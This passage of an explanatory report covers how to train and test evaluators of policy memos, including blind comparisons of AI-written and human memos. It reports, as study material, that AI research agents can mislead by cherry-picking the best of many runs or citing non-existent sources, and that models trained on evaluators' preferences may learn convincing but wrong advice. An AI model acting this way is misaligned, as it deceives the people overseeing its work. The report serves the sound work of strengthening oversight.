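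Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed a year later, teaches raters what each score should mean. The trainer defines each quality and describes what weak, average and strong performance look like. Each trainee then scores the same sample alone, and the trainer reveals and explains the target score. For the congestion memo, the sample might be a paragraph that mentions parking fees and bus lanes without saying why the memo rejects them. A trainee who likes the list might give it 2 out of 3 for its treatment of alternatives, then learn that the target is 1 because the paragraph doesn't compare the options.

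Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, pooled the research on four kinds of training. Frame-of-reference training improved the accuracy of ratings by 0.83 standard deviations, which would put the average trained rater ahead of about 80% of untrained ones. Training people to notice and record specific behaviour improved accuracy by 0.77, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (2019). Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, pooled more than four times as many studies of frame-of-reference training and found a smaller average benefit, about 0.5 standard deviations. The benefit also depended on how researchers measured accuracy, and seemed largest when they measured whether raters correctly distinguished better from worse performers on each quality or correctly recalled what people had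 done.

Accuracy in this research usually means closeness to a score that a few experts agreed on after watching the same performance. That standard is reasonable for a videotaped meeting between a manager and an employee, because experts can replay the tape and point to what the manager said. For the central recommendation of a strategic memo, however, the target score is only the experts' opinion. If they underestimate how quickly voters turn against a charge, the raters trained to match their scores will learn the same mistake.

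Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work, even where experts have a good standard. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, a study of surgical assessments, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to this training or to none, then had them rate trainees' stitching and knot tying. The training had no significant effect. Surgeons may already share a standard for a good knot, and a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

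There is also some evidence that the training helps more with bad work than with good. In experiments in which students rated videotaped managers, trained and untrained raters gave similar scores to a strong performance, but untrained raters gave higher scores to a weak one. If memo evaluators behave the same way, training would help them reject a poor memo but might not help them choose between two competent ones.

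### A standardisation session in two rounds

Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *I Code or AI Code*, describe how they prepared eight observers to score lessons in Hong Kong kindergartens. The observers used an established system that rates ten qualities of the contact between teachers and children, such as the teacher's sensitivity and the feedback children get, from 1 to 7. The preparation went as follows:

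1. A certified trainer spent two days taking the observers through the manual and scoring practice videos with them.
2. Each observer scored the same five classroom videos alone.
3. The trainer gave each observer individual feedback and then led a group discussion of the scores.
4. The observers scored five new videos alone, and the trainer again gave feedback and led a discussion.
5. Once their scores were close enough, the observers scored the other 77 videos. Two randomly chosen observers scored each video independently, and the researchers averaged the results.

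The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Values ranged from 0.672 to 0.861, above the minimum of 0.60 used in earlier studies with this system.

The second round tests observers on new videos because they may remember the answers for the five they discussed without having learned the standard. Double scoring continues the check after training ends. Fong and colleagues cite earlier research in which tired observers drifted from the standard over time, so a panel that marks memos all year should repeat the exercise every few months.

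A city could follow the same steps with ten old memos. Reading ten full memos would take most of a day, so evaluators could start with single sections, such as the discussion of alternatives from five of the memos. The trainer should expect evaluators to be right in some disagreements. If three evaluators independently give a paragraph a 2 and can point to wording in the rubric that supports the score, the rubric needs rewriting before anyone tries to correct the evaluators.

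### An hour of forecasting training

Forecasters can learn from events instead of a trainer's target scores. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that Philip Tetlock helped to lead, took part in four forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers answered some of the 100 to 150 questions posed each year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile before a given date. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports what happened when the team randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course.

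The tournaments used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened:

$$B = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given to outcome $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an evaluator says there is a 70% chance that the $6 charge will cut traffic by at least 10% in its first year. If it does, the score is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$. If it doesn't, the score is $0.7^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.98$. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.50.

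The course took less than an hour. It mainly taught people to start from how often an event had occurred in a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. An evaluator of the congestion memo would first look at the traffic figures from every city that has introduced a charge, then consider what is special about this one. The course also taught people to revise a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence, average independent estimates, use statistical models with care and watch for common biases. From the third year, it included a module on politics, with topics including the interests of powerful people and the influence of international institutions.

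Trained forecasters were more accurate in all four years. Chang and colleagues report a 6 to 11% improvement in Brier scores in their summary, but their results show 12% for the second year. A 10% improvement would lower an average score of 0.40 to 0.36, a modest gain that required few resources. The training also reduced overconfidence. The comparison includes only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year, so it leaves out people who lost interest early. The volunteers were also unusually well educated.

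In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes for the lessons they had used in explaining a forecast. Those who reported using comparison classes made more accurate forecasts, while the lessons on politics had no clear benefit. These correlations are based on self-reports, so they don't prove which lesson caused the improvement. But a city with one hour for training could reasonably use it to teach comparison classes.

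### Advice that never resolves

Every question in the tournaments had an answer within months, but nobody will ever learn whether the council should have chosen higher parking fees. Whether the course helps raters judge this kind of advice depends mainly on whether it taught a general habit or a skill that works only on questions like those in the tournaments.

Some of the evidence suggests that training teaches a general habit. The trained group kept its lead even though the questions changed every year and ranged from wars to currency unions. Asking what happened in similar cases makes as much sense for a ten-year forecast as for a ten-week one, and an evaluator who has become less overconfident should be less impressed by an exact figure for the state of the city centre in 2036.

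But practice transferred less well than the course did. People who had taken part in an earlier tournament were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Forecasters who returned to the same question and updated their forecast tended to be more accurate, but an evaluator who reads a memo once and scores it can't do this. Kahneman and Klein also thought there are almost no valid cues for predicting distant political events. If they are right, an evaluator trained by any method can do little better than admit to being very unsure.

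The tournaments also tested only forecasting, which is one part of the evaluator's job. Someone who forecasts next year's traffic well may not notice that a memo has left out the night-shift nurses, and has no special authority on how much their hardship should count. Forecasting training is therefore a good reason to trust an evaluator on a memo's predictions with set dates, a weaker reason to trust them on its long-term predictions, and no reason to trust them on its value choices.

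A city could get a better idea of how far ahead training improves forecasts by having trained and untrained evaluators forecast events three months, one year and three years away. If the trained group is more accurate only on events up to a year away, the city should not rely on training to improve ten-year forecasts. A lead that lasts to three years would make a longer-term benefit more plausible, though assuming one would still be a guess.

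### Testing an evaluator with planted flaws

If the city plants errors in memos itself, it knows the right answers without having to wait. Suppose it collects 40 memos, plants a serious error in 20 of them, and asks an evaluator to flag the flawed ones. She does this before training and again afterwards with 40 new memos. The last row of the table shows what a real improvement might have looked like.

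| | Flawed memos flagged (of 20) | Sound memos flagged (of 20) | Correct verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.51 |
| After training | 16 | 12 | 60% | 0.59 |
| A real improvement | 16 | 8 | 70% | 1.09 |

The rater's overall accuracy didn't change after the course. She gave four more correct verdicts on the flawed memos but four fewer on the sound ones, because she also raised more false alarms. If the test had contained only flawed memos, the city would have seen her detection rate rise from 60% to 80% and probably called the course a success.

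The last column contains d-prime, written d′, a measure from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that every memo makes the evaluator suspicious to some degree, that flawed memos do so more on average, and that she flags any memo that takes her past a threshold. d′ is the distance between her average suspicion of flawed memos and of sound ones, in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

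$H$ is the share of flawed memos she flags, $F$ is the share of sound memos she flags, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Before training, this gives $0.253 - (-0.253) = 0.51$, and afterwards $0.842 - 0.253 = 0.59$. The midpoint between the two $z$ values, with its sign reversed, gives the threshold:

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The rater's threshold for flagging a memo fell from 0 to −0.55, so she now flags memos with much less reason. Her ability to tell the memos apart has hardly changed. An email telling her to flag anything doubtful might have had the same effect.

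More suspicion can still be worthwhile if a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, depending on how common serious errors are. Suppose 10 of the next 100 memos contain a serious error. With her old habits, the evaluator would flag 6 of those and 36 of the 90 sound memos. With her new habits, she would flag 8 and 54. The city would catch two more bad memos but send 18 more good ones back for checking. That might be sensible for memos about bridges but wasteful for memos about office furniture.

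Forty memos are too few to say much about one person. The 95% interval for her first d′ runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, and the interval for the change runs from about −1.1 to 1.2, so the course could have helped her a lot or made her worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in d′ from 0.5 to 1.0, the city would need about 210 judgements of flawed memos and 210 of sound ones in each round. That is too many for one evaluator, but 21 evaluators could each judge ten flawed and ten sound memos before the course and the same number afterwards. This would measure the effect of the course, not any one graduate's improvement, and the city would need somewhat more than 21 people because judgements of the same memo aren't fully independent.

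A comparison group must also take the test twice without the course, since people may improve just by repeating it. Half the evaluators should get the first set of memos before training and the other half afterwards, in case one set is easier. Evaluators should not know how many memos contain flaws. They should also say what is wrong with each memo they flag, because flagging the $60 million forecast for its "lack of vision" would count as a hit in the table even though the evaluator had not found the error.

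### Agreement without accuracy

Many organisations skip this test and check only whether their evaluators agree more after training. Suppose two evaluators both changed as the table shows and otherwise judged each memo independently. They would agree on 52% of the memos before training and 60% afterwards, but their accuracy would be the same. Krippendorff's alpha would hardly change, but it can't correct for a mistake that evaluators learned from the same trainer.

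McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts of frame-of-reference training separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Instruction about standards increased agreement between raters but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. Repeated practice at rating improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. A trainer with three hours should therefore spend most of them on scoring samples and discussing the results rather than explaining the rubric.

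A single figure for agreement can also hide disagreement on individual criteria. Fong and colleagues had the AI model GPT-5 score 71 of the kindergarten lessons from transcripts. Its weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.681, which would have met the minimum for observers. Yet on six of the ten qualities, its scores had no significant correlation with the human scores. Both the model and the observers gave most classrooms high marks for the absence of hostility (5.87 and 6.96 on average) and low marks for developing concepts (2.83 and 2.43). This shared pattern raises kappa across all ten qualities, even when the two disagree about which classrooms are better. Evaluators who know that AI memos are usually clear and usually weak on alternatives could likewise reach a high kappa without agreeing on which memos are better, so the city should calculate agreement separately for each criterion.

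### Errors that leave no trace in the text

AI systems also make errors that are hard to plant in a memo. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, lists four ways a finished paper can mislead: comparing its method with a weak rival, citing a source that doesn't exist, reporting a run that nobody can reproduce, or presenting the best of many attempts as if it were the only one.

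The first two faults are easy to plant. The congestion memo already compares the charge with doing nothing, which is a very weak alternative, and anyone can invent a reference. The other two are much harder to plant because they lie outside the text. Suppose an AI system estimates the effect on traffic in twelve ways, gets falls of between 2% and 15%, and bases its memo on the 15% figure. Another system makes one careful estimate and also gets 15%. The two memos could be identical, and training would not help an evaluator tell them apart.

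To test for this error, the city would have to give evaluators logs of everything the system tried, and some of those logs would have to contain discarded estimates. Practising with such logs is worthwhile only if evaluators will also get them in their real work. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined had released their code, but only 38% had released the records needed to reproduce a run. They warn that the people who classified the systems agreed less on some other categories than on what had been released. Systems that write policy memos may differ, but a council that receives only six pages of prose can't inspect the rejected estimates.

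To collect real errors for its tests, the city could pay specialists to spend several days on a few AI memos. These errors would still be a biased sample, because they would include only those the specialists could find in that time. They would also come from a particular system, and a test built on last year's model may train people to look for mistakes that this year's no longer makes. A poor result on planted flaws is therefore more informative than a good one, because someone who misses a $9 million arithmetic error is unlikely to catch anything subtler.

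### Auditing whether reviewers understand what they approve

Trained evaluators can stop reading carefully after the course ends, particularly if AI systems produce more memos than they have time to read. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose a way for companies that develop AI to check for this problem. They worry that AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and that human approval means nothing if the people giving it don't understand what they approve. They found that reviewers in open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as the amount of code grew.

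A comprehension audit resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice so they can't cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why its authors designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results show. The people questioned may use AI tools to find and display documents, but not to analyse them or compose answers. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain it, and the auditors look for evidence that this person understood it when the work was approved.

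The result is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company may not release anything that depends on the work until the problem is fixed. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release. Failures should not count against individuals in their performance reviews, and individuals can appeal.

Auditors would examine only a sample. If reviewers don't understand a share $f$ of the work they approve, and the auditors pick $n$ pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

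$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

With $f$ at 25%, nine audits have a 92% chance of finding a failure and 17 have a 99% chance. With $f$ at 5%, a 90% chance takes 45 audits. Sampling like this would reveal a department that had largely stopped reading, but it would probably miss an occasional lapse unless the auditors had other clues about where to look. The calculation also assumes that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding.

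Bodkin and colleagues propose the audits but do not test them, so nobody yet knows whether they would improve decisions. The best support they cite is a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully. The audits would be expensive, because the auditors need to know the subject about as well as the people they question.

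The idea could also apply in a city hall, although it wasn't written for one. An auditor could ask the official who approved the $6 memo what would happen to revenue if traffic fell by 25% instead of 15%. The memo doesn't contain the answer, so the official would have to work it out by multiplying 30,000 vehicles by $6 and 250 days, which gives $45 million. Anyone who does this will probably notice that the memo's $60 million forecast assumes no fall in traffic.

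An official can understand a memo perfectly and still not notice what it leaves out. He might explain every figure and correct the revenue on the spot without ever having considered parking fees. The auditor would have to ask him which options the memo left out, and know enough about the city to recognise a poor answer.

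## Comparing AI and human advice blind

Evaluators notice omissions more easily when they can compare a memo with another on the same question. If a city analyst's six-page memo on congestion devotes a page to parking fees, anyone who also reads the AI system's memo will see that it doesn't mention them. The comparison also helps a council decide whether an AI system's advice is as good as what its own staff would have written. But many evaluators have firm opinions about AI, and those opinions can affect their scores if they know which memo the AI system wrote. In a blind comparison, the organiser hides who wrote each memo until everyone has finished scoring.

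### How to run a blind comparison

The organiser gives the AI system and the analyst the same brief, which for the congestion charge would contain the question, the traffic counts, the budget and a page limit. Deciding whether to add background that the analyst already knows is harder. She may remember that the council rejected a similar charge six years ago, but the AI system may have this information only if the brief includes it. Including it makes the comparison a fairer test of reasoning, while omitting it better shows what the council would get in practice.

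The organiser should fix the AI system's prompt in advance and use the first draft of the memo it writes. If somebody generates ten drafts and submits the best one, the comparison also tests how well that person chooses between drafts.

Someone who won't be scoring then puts both memos into the same template. The brief should set the length, because cutting a memo afterwards can remove the argument that made it good. Correcting the spelling in both memos is reasonable if the evaluators are meant to judge the advice.

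Each evaluator reads the two memos in random order, judges alone which is the better basis for a decision, and writes down why. Afterwards, the organiser asks which memo they think the AI system wrote. If about half of them guess correctly, the blinding probably worked. If 80% do, their opinions of AI may have affected the result. The guesses can mislead, though, because an evaluator who thinks a memo is weak may conclude from this that the AI system wrote it.

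Alternatively, each evaluator can read and score only one of the two memos, and the organiser compares the average scores. This is closer to real life, since a council normally gets one memo on a question. But evaluators can't see what one memo contains and the other lacks, and the organiser has to correct for some evaluators marking more strictly than others.

### How many pairs it takes

Suppose the city prepares 100 briefs on subjects from parking to libraries. The AI system and an analyst each write a memo on every brief, one evaluator judges each pair, and the AI system's memo wins 55 times. The 95% interval for its true rate of winning is roughly

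$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} = 0.55 \pm 0.10,$$

or 45% to 65%. The evaluators may slightly prefer the analysts' memos, or they may prefer the AI system's nearly two times out of three.

If $p$ is the true rate, the number of pairs that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference from an even split is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

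| True rate at which the AI memo wins | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 195 |
| 70% | 47 |

These figures assume that every pair has its own brief. It would be cheaper to write ten briefs and have ten evaluators judge each pair, which also gives 100 verdicts. But the ten verdicts on one pair are related, because a bad memo on libraries will lose with most readers. If the correlation between two evaluators' verdicts on the same pair is 0.2, the 100 verdicts are worth only as much as

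$$\frac{100}{1 + (10 - 1) \times 0.2} \approx 36$$

independent ones, and 55 wins would have an interval of about 39% to 71%. If the city wants to know how the system performs on its questions in general, it should usually spend money on more briefs before it spends more on extra readers for each.

### Retired officials and briefing notes

In *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, Safaei and Longo (2024) compared briefing notes written by a language model alone, by people alone, and by a language model with human editing. Including the edited notes matters because few governments would send a minister raw AI text, so most readers will get an edited version. Retired senior public servants judged the notes with a rubric. They were good judges for this purpose because they had read many briefing notes and no longer had jobs that AI could threaten.

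Safaei and Longo report that the officials did not find the unedited AI notes useful, although their comments suggested that such notes might help an analyst write her own. It is sensible to ask former officials about usefulness, but their answers are still opinions of the notes, and no minister acted on them.

A comparison that includes edited AI notes should ideally include edited human notes too. An hour of editing also improves a human note, so if edited AI notes beat unedited human ones, the editing may explain the difference.

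Safaei and Longo told only one of their two panels that AI was involved. Comparing the panels could in principle show whether knowing this changes people's verdicts, but two small panels might also differ simply because their members do. A repeat of the experiment would need to assign officials to the panels at random and recruit enough of them for those differences to average out.

Safaei and Longo's study design has held up better than their result on AI, which is now out of date. The article appeared in March 2024, before the models that a city could use today, and they expected AI to improve rapidly.

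### One researcher with AI and one without

A British comparison tested AI assistance on a longer task. In 2024, two government departments, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team to write two versions of a rapid evidence review on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. DSIT's *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review*, published in April 2025, reports that two researchers worked separately from the same briefing and rules about which studies to include. One used a mix of AI tools, then checked and edited the output by hand.

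The researcher who used AI finished in 23% less time overall and spent 56% less time analysing and synthesising the studies. The first AI-assisted draft was less fluent than the other researcher's and needed more revision.

But even without AI, one researcher can easily be 23% faster than another. With one person on each side, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from that of the person, and DSIT calls the exercise a case study whose results don't generalise. The same two people could have produced better evidence if each had reviewed the same two topics, one using AI for the first and the other using it for the second. Any constant difference in their speed, or in the difficulty of the topics, would then cancel out, although four reviews would still be very few.

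### When the label and the author vary separately

Readers who prefer a memo labelled "written by our analysts" to one labelled "generated by AI" may be reacting to the text or to the label. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) varied the two independently in an experiment in 11 African and Asian countries. The experiment recruited 366 people through the mailing lists and social media of the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research organisation that advises governments on food and farming. More than 80% had at least a master's degree, half held senior positions, and 35% said they had high potential to influence policy.

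Each person read a blog post that summarised a research paper on food systems. IFPRI researchers had written and published some of the posts before anyone planned the experiment. ChatGPT-4 wrote the others from the same papers, section by section, using uniform prompts. An assistant added figures from the papers and looked for glaring errors, but found none. The AI posts were within 60 words of the human ones in length, and all the posts had the same format and no IFPRI branding.

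Before reading, people saw a statement about who had written the post. For half of them it was false, and the researchers told everyone the truth afterwards. Readers then rated ten qualities, such as the title, the amount of detail, the tone and the clarity of the recommendations, from 0 to 4. The four groups came out in this order:

| | Readers believed people wrote it | Readers believed AI generated it |
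|---|---|---|
| People wrote it | Highest | Third |
| ChatGPT-4 wrote it | Lowest | Second |

To separate the effects, Keenan and colleagues fitted a model of this form, along with adjustments for readers' characteristics:

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + b_1 A + b_2 L + b_3 (A \times L)$$

$A$ is 1 if ChatGPT-4 wrote the post and 0 if people did, and $L$ is 1 if the statement named AI as the author. $b_1$ is the effect of AI writing on readers who think a person wrote the post, $b_2$ is the effect of labeling a human-written post as AI-generated, and $b_3$ is the extra change when AI wrote the post and the statement named AI as the author.

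AI posts scored about 5 to 6% lower, or roughly 0.2 points, when readers believed that people had written them. Truthfully telling readers that AI had written the posts offset this loss. Calling a human post AI-generated had no significant effect. The main estimates were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, which some alternative measures met. The researchers found no significant effect on how likely people said they were to share the post, reread it or look up the studies.

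Their explanation is that readers noticed something odd about an AI post with a human byline and valued it more once the statement cleared up the doubt. Readers may instead expect less of a machine, and so consider the same text mediocre from a researcher but decent from ChatGPT. In that case, the label would have changed their standard rather than the quality they perceived. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

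The results show that scores for separate criteria can be less independent than they look. When the statement named human authors, readers gave AI posts lower marks for visual presentation, even though the researchers had made it identical across posts. Readers also found the AI posts harder to understand, although a standard readability formula rated them easier, at American school grade 14.6 against 16.9 for the human posts. Readers' general impression of a post probably affected their scores on every criterion. They may also have wanted something more demanding than a blog post, since on average they said the ideal one would have 7.8 pages and 6.5 figures.

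### Two versions of the same result

The readability formula explains why the study's two versions seem to disagree. *Man vs. Machine* (Keenan, Koo and colleagues, 2024) described the AI posts as "objectively of higher quality" and reported that readers rated them lower anyway, which made the readers sound simply prejudiced. The 2026 article describes the AI posts only as "objectively more accessible" and reports that readers rated them marginally lower.

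The later wording is much better. The formula is based on word and sentence length, so it would give nearly the same grade to a post that recommended the opposite policy. The experiment did not measure whether either kind of post gave good advice, and only the assistant's check tested whether the posts described the papers correctly.

The published article also has a confusing passage that pairs each statement with the real author, which would mean that nobody was misled. According to the study's registration, *Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making* (Breisinger, 2023), half of the readers of each kind of post got the wrong statement. Breisinger filed the registration on 13 November 2023, after the first two of four recruitment rounds had started, so it protects less than usual against choosing an analysis to suit the data.

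Results for smaller groups need even more caution. People who had never used AI marked AI posts down by about 0.5 points, but rated them 0.9 points higher when the statement was truthful. Only about 140 participants were in this group, or roughly 35 for each combination of author and statement. The article's introduction also says that truthful disclosure helped more among people who had used AI, but its results section reports the opposite.

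### What disclosure does

Readers judge AI more harshly in fiction and poetry. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants for *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* and found that people rated creative writing lower, and saw it as less authentic, when they believed that an AI model had written it or helped with it. The penalty persisted across different kinds of text and despite several attempts to reduce it. Authenticity probably matters less in a memo on road charges, since few councillors care about the author's personal experience of traffic. This could explain why the policy readers showed no clear penalty, but 366 people are too few to rule out a small one.

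Policymakers do object to AI when they choose what to commission. Burlacu, in *GenAI*, asked 813 Italian policymakers to choose among hypothetical summaries of scientific evidence that differed in price, delivery time and production method, to estimate how much each feature mattered to them. The policymakers strongly disliked summaries that AI had produced alone, even when these were cheaper and faster. At the same price and speed, they preferred AI with expert review to both AI alone and experts alone. Telling them that the model had been validated for this kind of work made them more willing to accept it.

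This is compatible with the IFPRI experiment. Burlacu asked people to choose a method before they had seen any of its results, when caution is sensible. The IFPRI readers saw a finished post, and they also read in its AI statement that researchers had reviewed and edited it, which is close to the combination the Italians liked best.

A city can measure how much knowing who wrote a memo affects its own evaluators. They score the memos blind, the organiser reveals who wrote each one, and they score again without new evidence about the content. The blind scores are the better measure of the content. The change between rounds shows the effect of knowing the author, but it can understate that effect because some people will stick to their original score to seem consistent.

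Changing a score after learning who wrote a memo can be reasonable rather than prejudiced, because authorship is evidence about which errors to expect. An evaluator who learns that an AI system wrote the memo has good reason to check every source, because such systems often invent or misuse them. A city could therefore tell its fact-checkers who wrote the memo and have different people compare the quality of the advice without knowing.

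### Business plans by GPT-3.5 and by entrepreneurs

The best-known blind comparison in business strategy used startups' business plans. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, obtained 309 applications to a European accelerator, a programme that gives startups money and support. They removed incomplete plans and those in the local language, then randomly picked five that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected.

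For each plan, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the solution, the market analysis and the plan for reaching customers. They also used a language model to correct grammar and spelling in the entrepreneurs' own plans, so that typing errors wouldn't affect the ratings. In February 2024, 250 Americans with investment experience each rated ten plans in random order, without being told who had written them. Each evaluator saw only one version of a plan, either the entrepreneur's or GPT-3.5's. The analysis adjusted for differences between plans and for how strictly each evaluator rated.

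The evaluators scored innovation, execution, viability, writing and investment potential, and said what they would do with each startup. The table shows how much higher or lower they rated the AI versions. The figures for accepted plans combine two of the study's estimates.

| | All ten plans | Where the accelerator had rejected the entrepreneur | Where it had accepted the entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|---|
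| Overall score, in standard deviations | +0.14 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Would admit to the accelerator, in percentage points | +5 | +7 | +3 |
| Would like an introduction, in percentage points | +3 | +8 | −2 |
| Stated likelihood of investing, out of 100 | +2.6 | +5.9 | −0.8 |

An advantage of 0.14 standard deviations is small. If scores follow a normal curve, an AI plan would beat a human plan in about 54 of 100 random pairs. The advantage also depended on which human plans the AI plans were compared with. GPT-3.5 did better than applicants the accelerator had rejected and about as well as those it had admitted. If the researchers had drawn ten accepted plans, they would probably have reported a tie.

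The 2,500 ratings show fairly precisely how evaluators judged these ten plans, but much less precisely how they would judge business plans in general. GPT-3.5 also started with a problem the entrepreneurs had already found, and finding it may be the hardest part of starting a company. GPT-3.5 could describe any business that would solve the problem, while the entrepreneurs presumably had to propose one they could build. The evaluators could not check whether anybody could carry out the AI plan.

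As evidence that the evaluators' scores were meaningful, Csaszar and colleagues point out that the entrepreneurs' plans the accelerator had accepted scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than those it had rejected. The scores therefore agreed with decisions that had real consequences. But the accelerator also chose by reading applications, so its decisions are another set of judgements about startups and don't show which companies later succeeded. *Can AI Do Strategy?* aptly describes AI as rivalling professionals at producing plausible strategies.

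### GPT-3.5 as a judge of business plans

Csaszar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score 138 plans from a startup competition at a business school. Three to five judges, who were venture capitalists and other investors, had already scored each plan. The model used the same ten criteria as the judges. The researchers averaged its scores over three runs, which was sensible because single AI rankings of business models can be erratic. The correlation between the model's scores and the judges' average was 0.52.

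On a related measure, the intraclass correlation, the model agreed with the judges' average at 0.51, while individual judges agreed with one another at only 0.25. This makes the model look twice as consistent as the investors, but the comparison isn't fair, because a panel's average is more reliable than one judge. With about 3.9 judges for each plan, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of their average as

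$$\frac{3.9 \times 0.25}{1 + 2.9 \times 0.25} \approx 0.57.$$

If the competition had recruited a second panel of the same size, the two panels' averages would probably have correlated at about 0.57. A single extra investor would have correlated with the panel at about 0.38. GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, reached 0.52, so it agreed with the investors better than one more investor would have and nearly as well as a second panel.

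The agreement was strongest on the financial part of the plans (0.57) and weakest on how innovative they were (0.21). Investors may see something in a new idea that the model missed, or they may disagree so much among themselves about novelty that no set of scores could correlate well with theirs. Even a high correlation would not have shown that the scores were right, since the model may have learned the investors' biases from writing about startups. The researchers also left out the 81% of entries that depended partly on images.

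### Managers who work with AI

Most strategists will use AI to improve their own plans, so comparing finished AI and human documents covers only part of the question. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 976 managers to work on a strategic problem without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with Aristotle, a system the researchers had built for the purpose. Aristotle uses AI agents with different roles to guide managers through stating and testing the assumptions behind a strategy. The experiment used three of its ten agents.

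All the managers learned the same method, wrote down a theory of how their strategy would create value, and then revised it. Experts estimated the strategy's chance of success before and after the revision, and the managers did the same for their own work. The appendix by Camuffo and colleagues gives the averages, in per cent:

| | Experts, before | Experts, after | Managers, before | Managers, after |
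|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35.7 | 40.3 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.9 | 48.3 | 63.8 | 71.5 |
| Aristotle | 38.7 | 42.7 | 62.8 | 71.7 |

GPT-4o users gained 11.3 points on the experts' scores and the managers without AI gained 4.6, so the benefit of GPT-4o was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 11.

The experts saw no more improvement with Aristotle than without any AI. But the managers who used Aristotle raised their estimates of their own success by 8.9 points, the largest increase of the three groups. A company that asked its managers whether the system had helped would probably have bought it, even though the experts' scores favored an ordinary chatbot.

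Camuffo and colleagues report that the results varied with managers' experience and education. Aristotle improved the work of experienced managers without making them overconfident. Highly educated managers, such as those with PhDs, became more confident without producing better strategies. The shares in the appendix imply only about 36 people with PhDs in each AI group, so the education finding needs a larger trial before companies use it to choose software.

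The experts' scores also look noisy. Among managers who had no AI, the estimate for at least one strategy fell by 70 points after the revision, and another rose by 75. Editing seldom makes a plan that much worse or better. The appendix includes a code for the expert who rated each answer, and the code's averages suggest that two experts divided the work. If a strict expert read someone's first version and a generous one read the second, the plan would have seemed to improve even if it had not changed. Random assignment keeps such differences between experts from favouring one group on average, but they still make each group's result less precise.

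The experts' figures are also only forecasts, made after reading the plans. Nobody launched these strategies, so the study can't show whether the experts' 48% chance of success or the managers' 71% was more accurate.

### When the preferred memo has the worse reasoning

Evaluators can prefer the AI system's memos for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the advice. Suppose that the AI system's memo is the better written one in 80% of pairs but the better reasoned one in only 40%. If evaluators choose by the writing in half of the pairs and by the reasoning in the other half, the AI system wins

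$$0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 60\%$$

of the time, although the analysts reasoned better in most pairs. More pairs would not correct this. With 195 of them, the city would have an 80% chance of a statistically significant victory for the weaker reasoner.

The evaluators' written reasons give some indication of whether they preferred a memo for its advice or its writing. If most of them praise the winning memo's clarity and hardly any mention its revenue forecast, the city has learned which memo people like to read. That is useful for explaining a decision to the public, but much less useful when the council has yet to make the decision.

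The city can also test the preference by having half of the evaluators compare the analyst's memo with the $51 million version of the AI memo and half with the $60 million version. If the AI memo wins 60% of the time in both groups, the $9 million error did not affect the choice. If it wins 60% of the time without the error and 40% with it, evaluators are at least responding to the arithmetic. Detecting a drop of that size with 80% power takes about 95 independent verdicts on each version, so the city would need to plant similar errors across many briefs.

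A comparison like this goes out of date whenever a new model appears. To update it, the city can reuse the briefs and the analysts' memos, have the new model write its own memos, and recruit evaluators who haven't seen the earlier memos. It should keep the analysts' memos off the internet so that developers don't train models on them.

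## How convincing but wrong advice gets past evaluators

When evaluators choose the better-written memo and a developer trains the next version of the system on their choices, that version will write more of what they liked, including anything they mistook for good advice.

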